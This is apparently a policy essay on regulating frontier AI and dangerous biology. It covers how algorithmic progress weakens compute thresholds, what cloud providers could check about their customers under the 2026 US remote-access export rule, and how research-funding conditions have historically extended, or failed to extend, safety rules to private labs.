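Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too unstable to write into law. She cited small, recent models that outperformed older ones many times their size. Defenders of compute thresholds could reasonably answer at the time that, even if old models fell behind, the most capable model of the day would still be among the largest, so the threshold would catch it.

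That answer is much weaker now. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that outsiders' estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. An Anthropic colleague clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. So some of the best models in the world were below the line in California's law. The very largest Claude models may still have been above it, since Kaplan said only "most", and he did not say that any fell below Europe's 10²⁵.

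Kaplan credits better algorithms, meaning improvements in how developers design and train models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast such improvements reduce the compute that a given capability needs. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

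Here log is the natural logarithm, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they needed models that differed in little except compute, so they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. If C stays the same while b rises by 0.297, log F must fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. That divides the compute needed by e^1.77, or roughly 6.

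At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years). It would go from just above the American threshold to just below the European one, and a legislature might take nearly that long to debate a bill. The number of chips needed falls in proportion, as long as each does the same amount of useful work.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | H100s for the same 100-day run a year later |
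|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of the range | Never | 29,000 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate | 15 months | 4,800 |
| 9-fold | Estimate for the most efficient models at each date | 13 months | 3,200 |
| 50-fold | High end of the range | 7 months | 580 |

The range is very wide, mainly because k rests on only twelve models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family that produced the highest figures. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, but they lacked the data to check this. Sixfold is therefore a rough estimate, and Kaplan's disclosure gives some reason to think it might be low. If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models by more than they did for older ones, algorithms improved faster than the data suggested.

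Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* summarises Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining results were almost identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would have seen almost no change. OpenAI's o3, which was trained heavily by reinforcement learning, scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite a better pretraining result. The tests used different settings, so the exact gaps may not be reliable. California's law closes this loophole by counting reinforcement learning and later modifications towards its total, but the total still can't distinguish operations that add a lot of capability from those that add little.

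A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training one copy of a 32-billion-weight model by large-scale reinforcement learning and another on examples produced by its much larger R1 model. On a hard American mathematics exam, the first copy solved 47% of the problems and the distilled copy solved 73%. The distilled copy benefited from all the compute that went into R1, but a simple count of its own training compute would not include it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

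The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule depends on knowing which model's outputs the developer trained on, and a developer who used them without permission has good reason not to disclose it.

Finally, a model's owner can improve its answers by using more computation each time it runs, for example by running many copies on the same problem and picking the best result. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that small models could match larger ones this way. A training threshold does not count this extra computation. The owner still needs enough chips, because every new problem requires the extra computation again. Someone with few chips might get one excellent answer but could not serve a million users or run thousands of AI agents at once.

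### Repairing the threshold

Governments can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its own, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. It is harder to say whether governments should raise or lower the threshold.

Developers are building more data centres, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability each year, so if models become dangerous at a certain level of capability, the threshold should fall. A regulator who raises it to keep the workload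 manageable will exempt models as capable as those that caused concern two years earlier.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. This suits a law meant to monitor the most advanced models, but not one meant to prevent a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, because the danger remains when larger training runs raise the threshold.

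Another option is to regulate the developer instead of the model. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and also meet the 10²⁶-operation threshold, so a rich company with only efficient models would still be exempt from them. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed using the company's size, measured for instance by its spending on AI research, as the main trigger. This would cover an efficient frontier developer however few operations its latest model took, but not a small company that copied its methods.

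Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories set common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss describes the result of training, so better algorithms don't make it a less meaningful measure, as they do with a FLOP count. Kaplan is open to shared measures but objects to a limit based on loss alone, partly because it could push developers into more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. It would also have independent evaluators inside the laboratories. These would be better measures of danger, but they require much more expertise and cooperation than counting operations.

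### Why chips still limit research

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, though his figures might seem to show that chips no longer matter much. Anthropic's spending supports his view. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

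A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost roughly $140 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. Yet most of that bill was for research and development. Much of it presumably pays for experiments, failed runs and generating training data, which help a company find the methods that make its final runs so cheap.

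A limit on a developer's total stock of chips could therefore slow its research even when no single run comes near a legal threshold. This applies mainly to the leading developers, because a follower that learns a leader's methods or distils its models can skip most of the experiments and use its chips just for the final run.

In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worried about plans for an international agreement under which developers would publish their algorithms while inspectors monitored all large clusters of chips. If frontier models need so little compute, clusters too small to attract inspectors might soon be enough to build dangerous ones. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that the strongest Claude model had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods would cut this to a third, or about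 10²⁶. Nesov's figures are an outsider's guesses, and on the sixfold estimate the remaining margin would shrink quickly.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A government that wanted to control frontier research through chips would also have to supervise the owners of the rest, at least those with several thousand chips in one place. The number of chips needed to reach a given capability will fall as algorithms improve, so chip controls are better at delaying a capability than at preventing it permanently.

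### Training data as a controlled input

Developers need data as well as chips, but a government usually cannot withhold data. Much of the text that language models learn from is already on the Internet, and anyone can copy it.

Removing a narrow subject from the training data can still change what a model can do. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by filtering out text related to biological weapons and training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. The models had little knowledge of the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer. They were also resistant to relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering works best when the material is also hard to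 find.

Some biological data meets that condition. In 2026 researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort pathogen data into levels, much as they sort laboratories by biosafety level. Most data would stay open, but only approved users could get the small part most likely to help an AI model predict or design dangerous properties, such as how easily a virus spreads.

The plan is plausible for new results of this kind, because they come from expensive experiments in a limited number of laboratories, many of which already depend on government funding or licences. It can do little about results that are already public. It would also restrict models built for biology far more than general-purpose models, whose developers can do without any one specialised dataset.

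## Cloud providers and other suppliers that check their customers

A government that wants to control a material can make the sellers identify their customers, refuse some of them, keep records and report suspicious orders, rather than check every buyer itself. Banks have long had such duties, usually called know-your-customer rules, under laws against money laundering. In biology, the suppliers best placed to take on these duties are the companies that make DNA to order, and in AI they are the cloud providers.

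### DNA synthesis companies

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and posts it back. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen their orders. They compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine institution with a plausible use for it. The US government recommended similar screening in 2010 but did not require it.

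Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones, so screening produces false alarms that a trained person has to review. A rival that skips this work can charge less and deliver sooner.

In April 2024 the White House tried to fix this through rules for buyers. Its new framework would have required anyone who spent federal research money on synthetic DNA to use a supplier that declared it screened orders. The framework also covered makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The requirement was due to begin in spring 2025, but on 5 May President Trump's order on biological research gave his science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the office missed that deadline. The government has since issued a new screening policy, but it covers only federal grantees.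 The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to close that gap.

A company that spends its own money can therefore still buy from a supplier that does not screen. This is a serious weakness, because a buyer needs only one such supplier. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and all but two shipped them. Selling the fragments was legal, but the result suggests that many of the suppliers would not have stopped a determined buyer.

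An AI developer would have a harder time finding another supplier than a DNA buyer would, because dozens of companies sell DNA but few can rent out tens of thousands of connected chips.

### What a cloud provider could check

The fullest proposal for using these companies comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They would give cloud providers four jobs:

- **Securing.** The provider protects the model's weights, and the developer's other secrets, from theft.
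- **Record keeping.** It keeps high-level information on who used its chips and how much, which investigators could consult after an accident.
- **Verifying.** It confirms who the customer is and checks some of what the customer has told the regulator, such as the size of a training run.
- **Enforcing.** It limits or cuts off the computing power of a customer that breaks the rules.

Cloud providers already do some of this checking for commercial reasons. They need to know whom to bill and for how many hours, and customers expect them to keep hackers out. They could also act much faster than a court. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip in the middle of a training run and restore it the next day if it made a mistake, whereas a government cannot easily recover a chip that a company has exported.

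The harder question is how much a provider can tell about its customer's work without reading the customer's code or data.

| What a regulator might want to know | Can the provider tell? |
|---|---|
| Who is renting the chips | Usually, although a shell company can hide the real user |
| How many chips, and for how long | Yes, from its billing records |
| Whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one | Probably, from basic technical data about how the chips are working |
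| What data the model is learning from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test | Not without access to the customer's code and data |
| What the model is for, and what it will be able to do | No |

Suppose a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days. The provider knows that the chips can have done at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and that at a typical 40% of full speed they would have done about 10²⁶. It could therefore tell a regulator that a run above California's threshold may have taken place. But the bill would be the same if the customer had run a hundred smaller experiments, so the provider would also need the technical data to distinguish the two cases.

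A DNA company can compare a whole order with a list of dangerous sequences, but it loses control of the DNA on delivery. A cloud provider keeps control of its chips while the customer uses them, but there is no list of dangerous computations to check the work against. The provider can therefore enforce a rule about the size of a training run or the identity of the customer far better than a rule about dangerous capabilities.

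Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will narrow this gap. It would use special hardware to let a customer prove something about a computation, for example that it included a certain safety test, without revealing the code. They say this needs more research. They also list two open problems: customers may disguise one kind of work as another, and developers may move to countries where providers don't check them.

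### The customer-identification rule

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. He was mainly concerned about hackers who rented American servers under false names. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

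The department combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024. Each provider would have needed a written programme for collecting a customer's name, address, means of payment and other details, and would have had to make its foreign resellers do the same. American customers would only have had to show that they were American. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on domestic customers too, if their computing reached the frontier level, because a dangerous model could just as easily come from an American company.

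The department did not finish the rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reporting duty. Trump's own 2021 order still supports the identity checks, but the proposal appears to have stalled.

Export law did not fill the gap, because in 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It repeated this advice in 2014. A data centre could therefore legally let a foreign company use chips that nobody could have shipped to that company without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In August 2026 the US government was studying how much Chinese developers relied on such remote access, according to *US reviews China's remote access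 to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a strong model that drew attention to the practice.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The bureau changed course on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. The rule uses the bureau's existing power over the chips themselves, rather than treating chip rental as an export. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will rent out a lot of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Under the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials decide each application on its merits.

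The requirement applies when the supplier has "knowledge" that the chips are for this use, so a seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. It also continues after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by another law firm, adds that this applies even if the present owner had no part in the original purchase.

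Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", a real threat to a company that depends on buying each new generation of chips. The government uses its control over the chips to get data centres to check their customers, even though the data centres are abroad and may have no American owners.

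The legal position of the older arrangements is less clear. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about them "contestable", and an operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have an obvious argument in its defence.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. But a Chinese shopping company may well train language models too, so the provider has to determine which of the two the company is using the provider's chips for. Because billing records cannot show this, the exemption will probably depend on the customer's word or on closer monitoring.

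The same rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also removes a control on exporting model weights that the government had never enforced. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

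### How much computing power the threshold allows

A licence is required above a "total processing performance", or TPP, of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of those would reach it.

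If each H100 again averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 760 of them together do about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, takes about 380 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes more than ten years. The chips would draw about one megawatt, which is very little for a data centre.

The limit is strict at present, because a Chinese developer that stayed below it at one site could not train a leading model there in any useful time. It will become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then a year from now the same 760 H100s could take about two months to train a model as good as one that takes them 380 days today.

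The rule also adds up the chips at "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and copy data between them as a single system. For example, an operator that rents out 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites crosses the threshold, though neither site would alone. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the threshold by dividing its building in two on paper.

A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, and nobody would see the total unless the operators reported to a common authority. Splitting the chips this way would badly hamper a single training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would not hamper separate experiments, which appear to take up a large part of a leading developer's compute. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the bureau adds up the chips, so the details may change after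 the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

### Early effects and remaining gaps

Some data centres seem to be reacting before the February deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives second-hand reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. The new licences for shipping chips to south-east Asia may explain part of the reaction.

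Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. No chip crosses a border in that case, so export rules have little to apply to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's aim as stopping companies from getting round the export rules through "data centers in third countries", which leaves out data centres in the United States.

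The United States has even tried to make chip buyers in China check who uses their chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions for approved sales of advanced chips to Chinese customers include know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. American officials have much less power to check those procedures in China than in Texas or even Malaysia. Their main sanction is to refuse the next shipment, which works only if the buyer can't get enough chips elsewhere.

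### Who owns the machines that train American models

The remote-access rule does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because it applies based on where the customer has its headquarters. A legislature could write a similar rule based on the amount of computing instead. Whether it would work depends on how much frontier training runs on computers the developer does not own.

Developers do not routinely publish that share, but the ownership of their largest sites gives a rough picture. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have also built mainly for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mostly on computers that belong to other companies. The arrangements for four of the big sites, as the companies described them in 2025, were quite different from one another:

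| Site | Developer that uses it | Who owns or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | Crusoe built it, and Oracle runs the computers and rents them to OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Memphis, Tennessee | xAI | xAI |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | Meta | A joint venture, 80% of it owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta, which leases the site |

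A law would have to say exactly who counts as the provider. In Louisiana, Blue Owl's funds own most of the buildings, but a landlord knows little about what the computers inside are doing. Heim and colleagues have in mind the company that both owns and operates the data centre, a description that may be hard to apply when several companies divide the ownership.

Developers that rent computers can also switch to owning them. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. If checks applied only to rented computers, developers would have another reason to build their own.

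Heim and colleagues would count a company that supplies computing power to its own researchers as a provider, so that Google could not avoid the duties by calling its training "internal". This closes the loophole on paper, but Google's cloud staff would be reporting on Google's researchers. The main advantage of a gatekeeper is that someone other than the developer does the checking, and that would be lost. The records might still be useful, since falsifying them could be an offence, but a regulator would need its own inspectors to verify them.

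Even a provider that is a separate company may not be independent of the AI developer it supplies. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. All three cloud companies also develop AI models that compete with their customers' models. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published in January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff found that the cloud companies in these partnerships had gained rights to a share of revenue or profits, and that the developers had promised to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services.

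Cloud providers also have a lot of revenue to lose. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in commercial business it had under contract but had not yet delivered. A DNA company that refuses a suspicious order loses one sale, whereas cutting off OpenAI would hurt Microsoft's order book and the value of its OpenAI shares.

This is Kraakman's problem of the gatekeeper that prefers to keep a paying customer, on an unusually large scale. It matters less for simple duties, such as reporting a customer's chip-hours to the government, because the provider doesn't have to judge anyone and would risk a large fine by leaving some out. It matters much more when the provider must notice that something is wrong and stop it. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by letting the provider cut off a customer only on the regulator's instructions.

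### Privacy and market power

Customers have good reasons to dislike being watched by a supplier, since the records might expose confidential work and a government could use them for purposes unrelated to AI safety. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would cover only a few very large corporate customers, and that providers could rely mostly on billing and technical information they already hold. They add that European privacy law protects individuals much more strictly than companies.

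The first two points are persuasive on personal privacy. A student who rents one chip for a weekend falls far below every threshold. But the leading developers are more worried about trade secrets, which personal data law does little to protect. A competitor can use the date and size of a training run to estimate when a new model will appear, and three of the largest cloud providers compete with these developers. The Federal Trade Commission's staff had already raised the concern that developers' partnerships with cloud companies could give those companies sensitive technical and business information. A provider could keep its compliance records away from the teams that build its own models, as banks separate departments with conflicting interests, and send its reports only to the regulator.

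One objection is that new duties would favour the biggest cloud companies, which can most easily afford compliance staff. These companies could also use the rules as an excuse to demand information from a rival or refuse it service. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the rules would apply only to providers that can host training runs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and providers of that size can afford to keep some records.

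That reply addresses the cost of compliance better than the danger of abuse, since the few companies big enough to be covered are the ones with the most power over developers. A developer in the middle of a training run cannot move tens of thousands of chips' worth of work to another provider overnight, so it would need a quick way to appeal to the regulator if its provider cut it off. The November 2026 rule also has a lower threshold, about 760 H100s, which covers many data centres that could never host a frontier training run, some of them run by small companies without a legal department.

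Strict checks could also drive customers to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues accept that foreign governments in particular may hesitate to use American clouds if the provider has to report on them to the US government. This risk is lower while the best chips depend on American technology, because the United States can also attach conditions to the chips in foreign data centres.

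## Conditions attached to research funding

Grant conditions have much more force over universities than over companies that pay for their own research, because most universities cannot easily replace the money. Governments have therefore had to find other ways to apply the same rules to companies.

### How one grant binds a whole institution

The best-developed example is the NIH Guidelines, the agency's rules on recombinant DNA research. Under the current edition (NIH, 2024), an institution that takes NIH money for any recombinant DNA project must make all its recombinant DNA research follow the rules, "irrespective of the source of funding". It must also set up a biosafety committee to review experiments. Since June 2025 it has had to publish the committee's minutes, according to *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of NIH's standard grant terms.

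Suppose a drug company pays for a project in one university laboratory, and the scientists ignore the rules. NIH has no grant to withdraw from that project, but it can suspend or end its grants for recombinant DNA research in every other laboratory on the campus. It can also require those laboratories to get its approval before starting new projects. Scientists in the other laboratories therefore have a strong reason to care whether their colleagues follow the rules, and they are much more likely to notice a violation than an official in Washington is.

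These conditions apply only to institutions that receive funding, which include some companies. A biotechnology firm with a single NIH grant for recombinant DNA work has the same duties as a university. In August 2026, the agency proposed a broader policy on biohazards. The draft, NIH (2026), would cover all of an institution's biomedical laboratory research with biohazards if the institution received any NIH money. For institutions without NIH money, the agency could only ask the public how to encourage voluntary compliance.

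Grant conditions can also carry penalties beyond the loss of the grant. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires recipients to agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. Because of that wording, a recipient that lies about its compliance may owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Employees who know about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which makes violations harder to hide.

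### Recombinant DNA and the companies outside the rules

When biologists first made recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, some worried that they might accidentally make a harmless bacterium cause disease. In 1974 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on principles for resuming the work. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into the NIH Guidelines, which the agency issued on 23 June 1976. Riskier experiments required a more secure laboratory, a weakened strain of bacteria or both, and NIH prohibited a few outright.

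The first edition of the recombinant DNA Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose the same rules on the scientists they funded, but companies remained free to ignore the rules. Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time, describes how officials tried to close this gap in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. A committee of federal agencies examined existing laws, including those on toxic substances and communicable disease, and concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could extend the Guidelines to all recombinant DNA research.

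Members of Congress introduced twelve bills over the next two years. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) briefing by Johnson (1982), recounts that the two main bills got through committee but neither reached the floor of its chamber. By then the sponsors had scaled back their plans. According to Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, the House bill had become a two-year interim measure to apply NIH's safety requirements to both public and private work. A senator tried again in 1980 with a bill that would only have required unfunded institutions and companies to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it.

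The bills failed for several reasons. Legislators argued over whether a federal law should override stricter local rules, which The Harvard Crimson in 1978 called the main controversy. Scientists lobbied hard against the heavy penalties in the early drafts. The danger also began to look smaller once infectious disease specialists, whom the Guidelines' original drafters had barely consulted, joined the discussion.

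A law that covers private experiments also has to comply with the US Constitution. Fogleman (1987) argued in *Regulating Science* that a ban aimed at the content of biotechnology research would probably be unconstitutional, but that narrowly drafted safety rules should survive a challenge. Most of the Guidelines' requirements were narrow safety rules, so the Constitution was probably not the main obstacle to such a law.

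After the bills failed, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency in late 1978 to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to industry. In 1980 NIH added a procedure for companies to register projects voluntarily and have its committee review them. Companies worried that competitors might see what they submitted, and Fredrickson admitted that NIH had limited power to protect trade secrets.

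### The Cambridge ordinance

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), succeeded where Congress had failed. In 1976 the two universities agreed to pause their riskier experiments while a board of local citizens studied the matter. On 7 February 1977 the city council voted nine to nil to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which applied to "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city, whoever paid for them.

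The council made the existing NIH Guidelines binding under local law and added some requirements, such as a safety manual, a community representative on each institution's committee and an investigation of any unusual illness among laboratory workers. A city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. The fine of $200 a day was too small to deter Harvard or a drug company, but the health commissioner could also close the facility.

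At first the ordinance mostly affected the universities. In 1980 Biogen, a Swiss-based biotechnology company, announced plans for a plant in Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that officials could do little to block it, because the law required only that a laboratory follow the Guidelines and accept local monitoring. Some councillors wanted stricter rules for manufacturing, and a Biogen official said the company would go elsewhere if the city didn't want it.

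In April 1981 the Cambridge city council passed a compromise, a new ordinance aimed mainly at private firms that required annual inspections of large-scale plants and health checks for employees. The Harvard Crimson noted that Biogen officials had said they would be happy to follow the NIH rules. The company opened its Cambridge site in 1983. By 2000 more than 40 companies were doing recombinant DNA work in the city, according to *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000). The city's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still requires a permit and bans work that needs the highest level of containment.

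Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. But Cambridge had an unusual advantage, because biotechnology companies wanted to be within walking distance of Harvard and MIT. *Beneath the biotech boom*, an MIT article on the historian Robin Scheffler's work, mentions that some early firms, mostly in California, did look for places with weaker rules, so a town without two famous universities might well have lost Biogen.

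### Why companies followed voluntary rules

No law made companies follow the Guidelines outside places like Cambridge, but Johnson reported in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, a chapter written about ten years after Asilomar, says that companies also submitted research proposals to NIH's committee.

This evidence is weak because NIH had no right to inspect company laboratories and neither source gives a compliance rate. If a company had quietly ignored the rules, neither source would have recorded it. Much of the praise also came from officials who ran the system and executives who preferred it to a statute.

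Fear of legislation probably explains much of the early compliance. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* expected Congress to restrict all researchers, including those in "previously unregulated industry labs". Richard Mahoney of the chemical company Monsanto later argued that business could either help write the rules or fight them and end up with worse ones. But companies kept sending proposals to NIH after the bills failed, so they must have had other reasons too.

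One reason for companies to comply was liability. If a company's bacteria had made someone ill, the company would have struggled to justify to a jury ignoring a standard that every major university followed. Companies also wanted the public to trust a new and frightening technology. Both motives are plausible, but no serious accident came to light that would have tested them.

The need for product approval gave companies a more durable reason to comply. The FDA decided to treat every drug made with recombinant DNA as new, so a company that wanted to sell one had to satisfy the agency about how it was made. By the mid-1980s some companies were bypassing NIH's committee and taking their proposals straight to the agency that would regulate the product and could keep it off the market.

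Compliance had also become easier. In 1981 NIH exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in roughly 80% of experiments, and by the mid-1980s the exemptions covered nearly 90% of all recombinant DNA work. Companies might have behaved differently if the rules had stayed burdensome.

### Research that moved to other money

Federal funding limits on human embryonic stem cell research did not stop institutions from doing the same work with other money. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin nevertheless isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with funding from the company Geron. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal grants for work on existing cell lines, but not for work on new ones.

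Scientists who could find other money carried on. By 2004 Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard had made 17 new cell lines with private funds, and that November California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research. Universities that did both kinds of work had to keep separate accounts, and often separate equipment, so that nothing bought with federal money was used on ineligible cells. This was wasteful and presumably put off laboratories without rich donors, but Harvard's other grants were never at risk. California attached ethical rules to its own grants, so much of the research came under state conditions instead of federal ones.

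In 2017 news emerged that a team at the University of Alberta had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had paid for the work, hoping to develop a vaccine. Critics feared that the results, published in January 2018, would help someone recreate smallpox. The project fell outside US funding policy because it used no federal money and took place in Canada. In any case, the main US policy on research with potential for misuse covered only 15 agents, and horsepox was not one of them.

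The US policy of July 2026 forbids using federal money to reconstruct an extinct agent. It would still not cover a company that repeated the horsepox work at its own expense in a laboratory without federal grants.

President Trump's May 2025 order was supposed to address this through a strategy for research without federal funding. The White House also asked officials to propose any legislation they needed, and both documents were due by the start of November 2025. The July 2026 policy, issued more than eight months after that deadline, left the question to a working group that would "explore" possible actions.

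For now, the government "strongly encourages" unfunded institutions to adopt similar oversight and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later. That may worry a start-up that hopes for a grant, but not a company with no plans to apply.

Even at institutions with federal grants, the policy is weaker than the NIH Guidelines. These institutions must look for privately funded experiments of the forbidden kind and report them once a year, but the U.S. government only encourages them to stop the work. The 2025 order also called for grant recipients to certify that they did not run or fund certain dangerous research, though the wording may cover only work abroad. The new policy's list of required grant terms omits this certification, although the order remains in force.

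| US funding rule | What a grant brings under the rule | Institutions with no such funding |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | All recombinant DNA research at an institution with NIH money for such work | Voluntary |
| Stem cell policy, 2001–2009 | Only the federally funded project | Not covered |
| Pathogen policy, July 2026 | A ban on federally funded work, and a duty to report privately funded work | Encouraged to adopt similar oversight |
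| Draft NIH biosafety policy, August 2026 | All biomedical laboratory research with biohazards at an institution with any NIH money | Voluntary |

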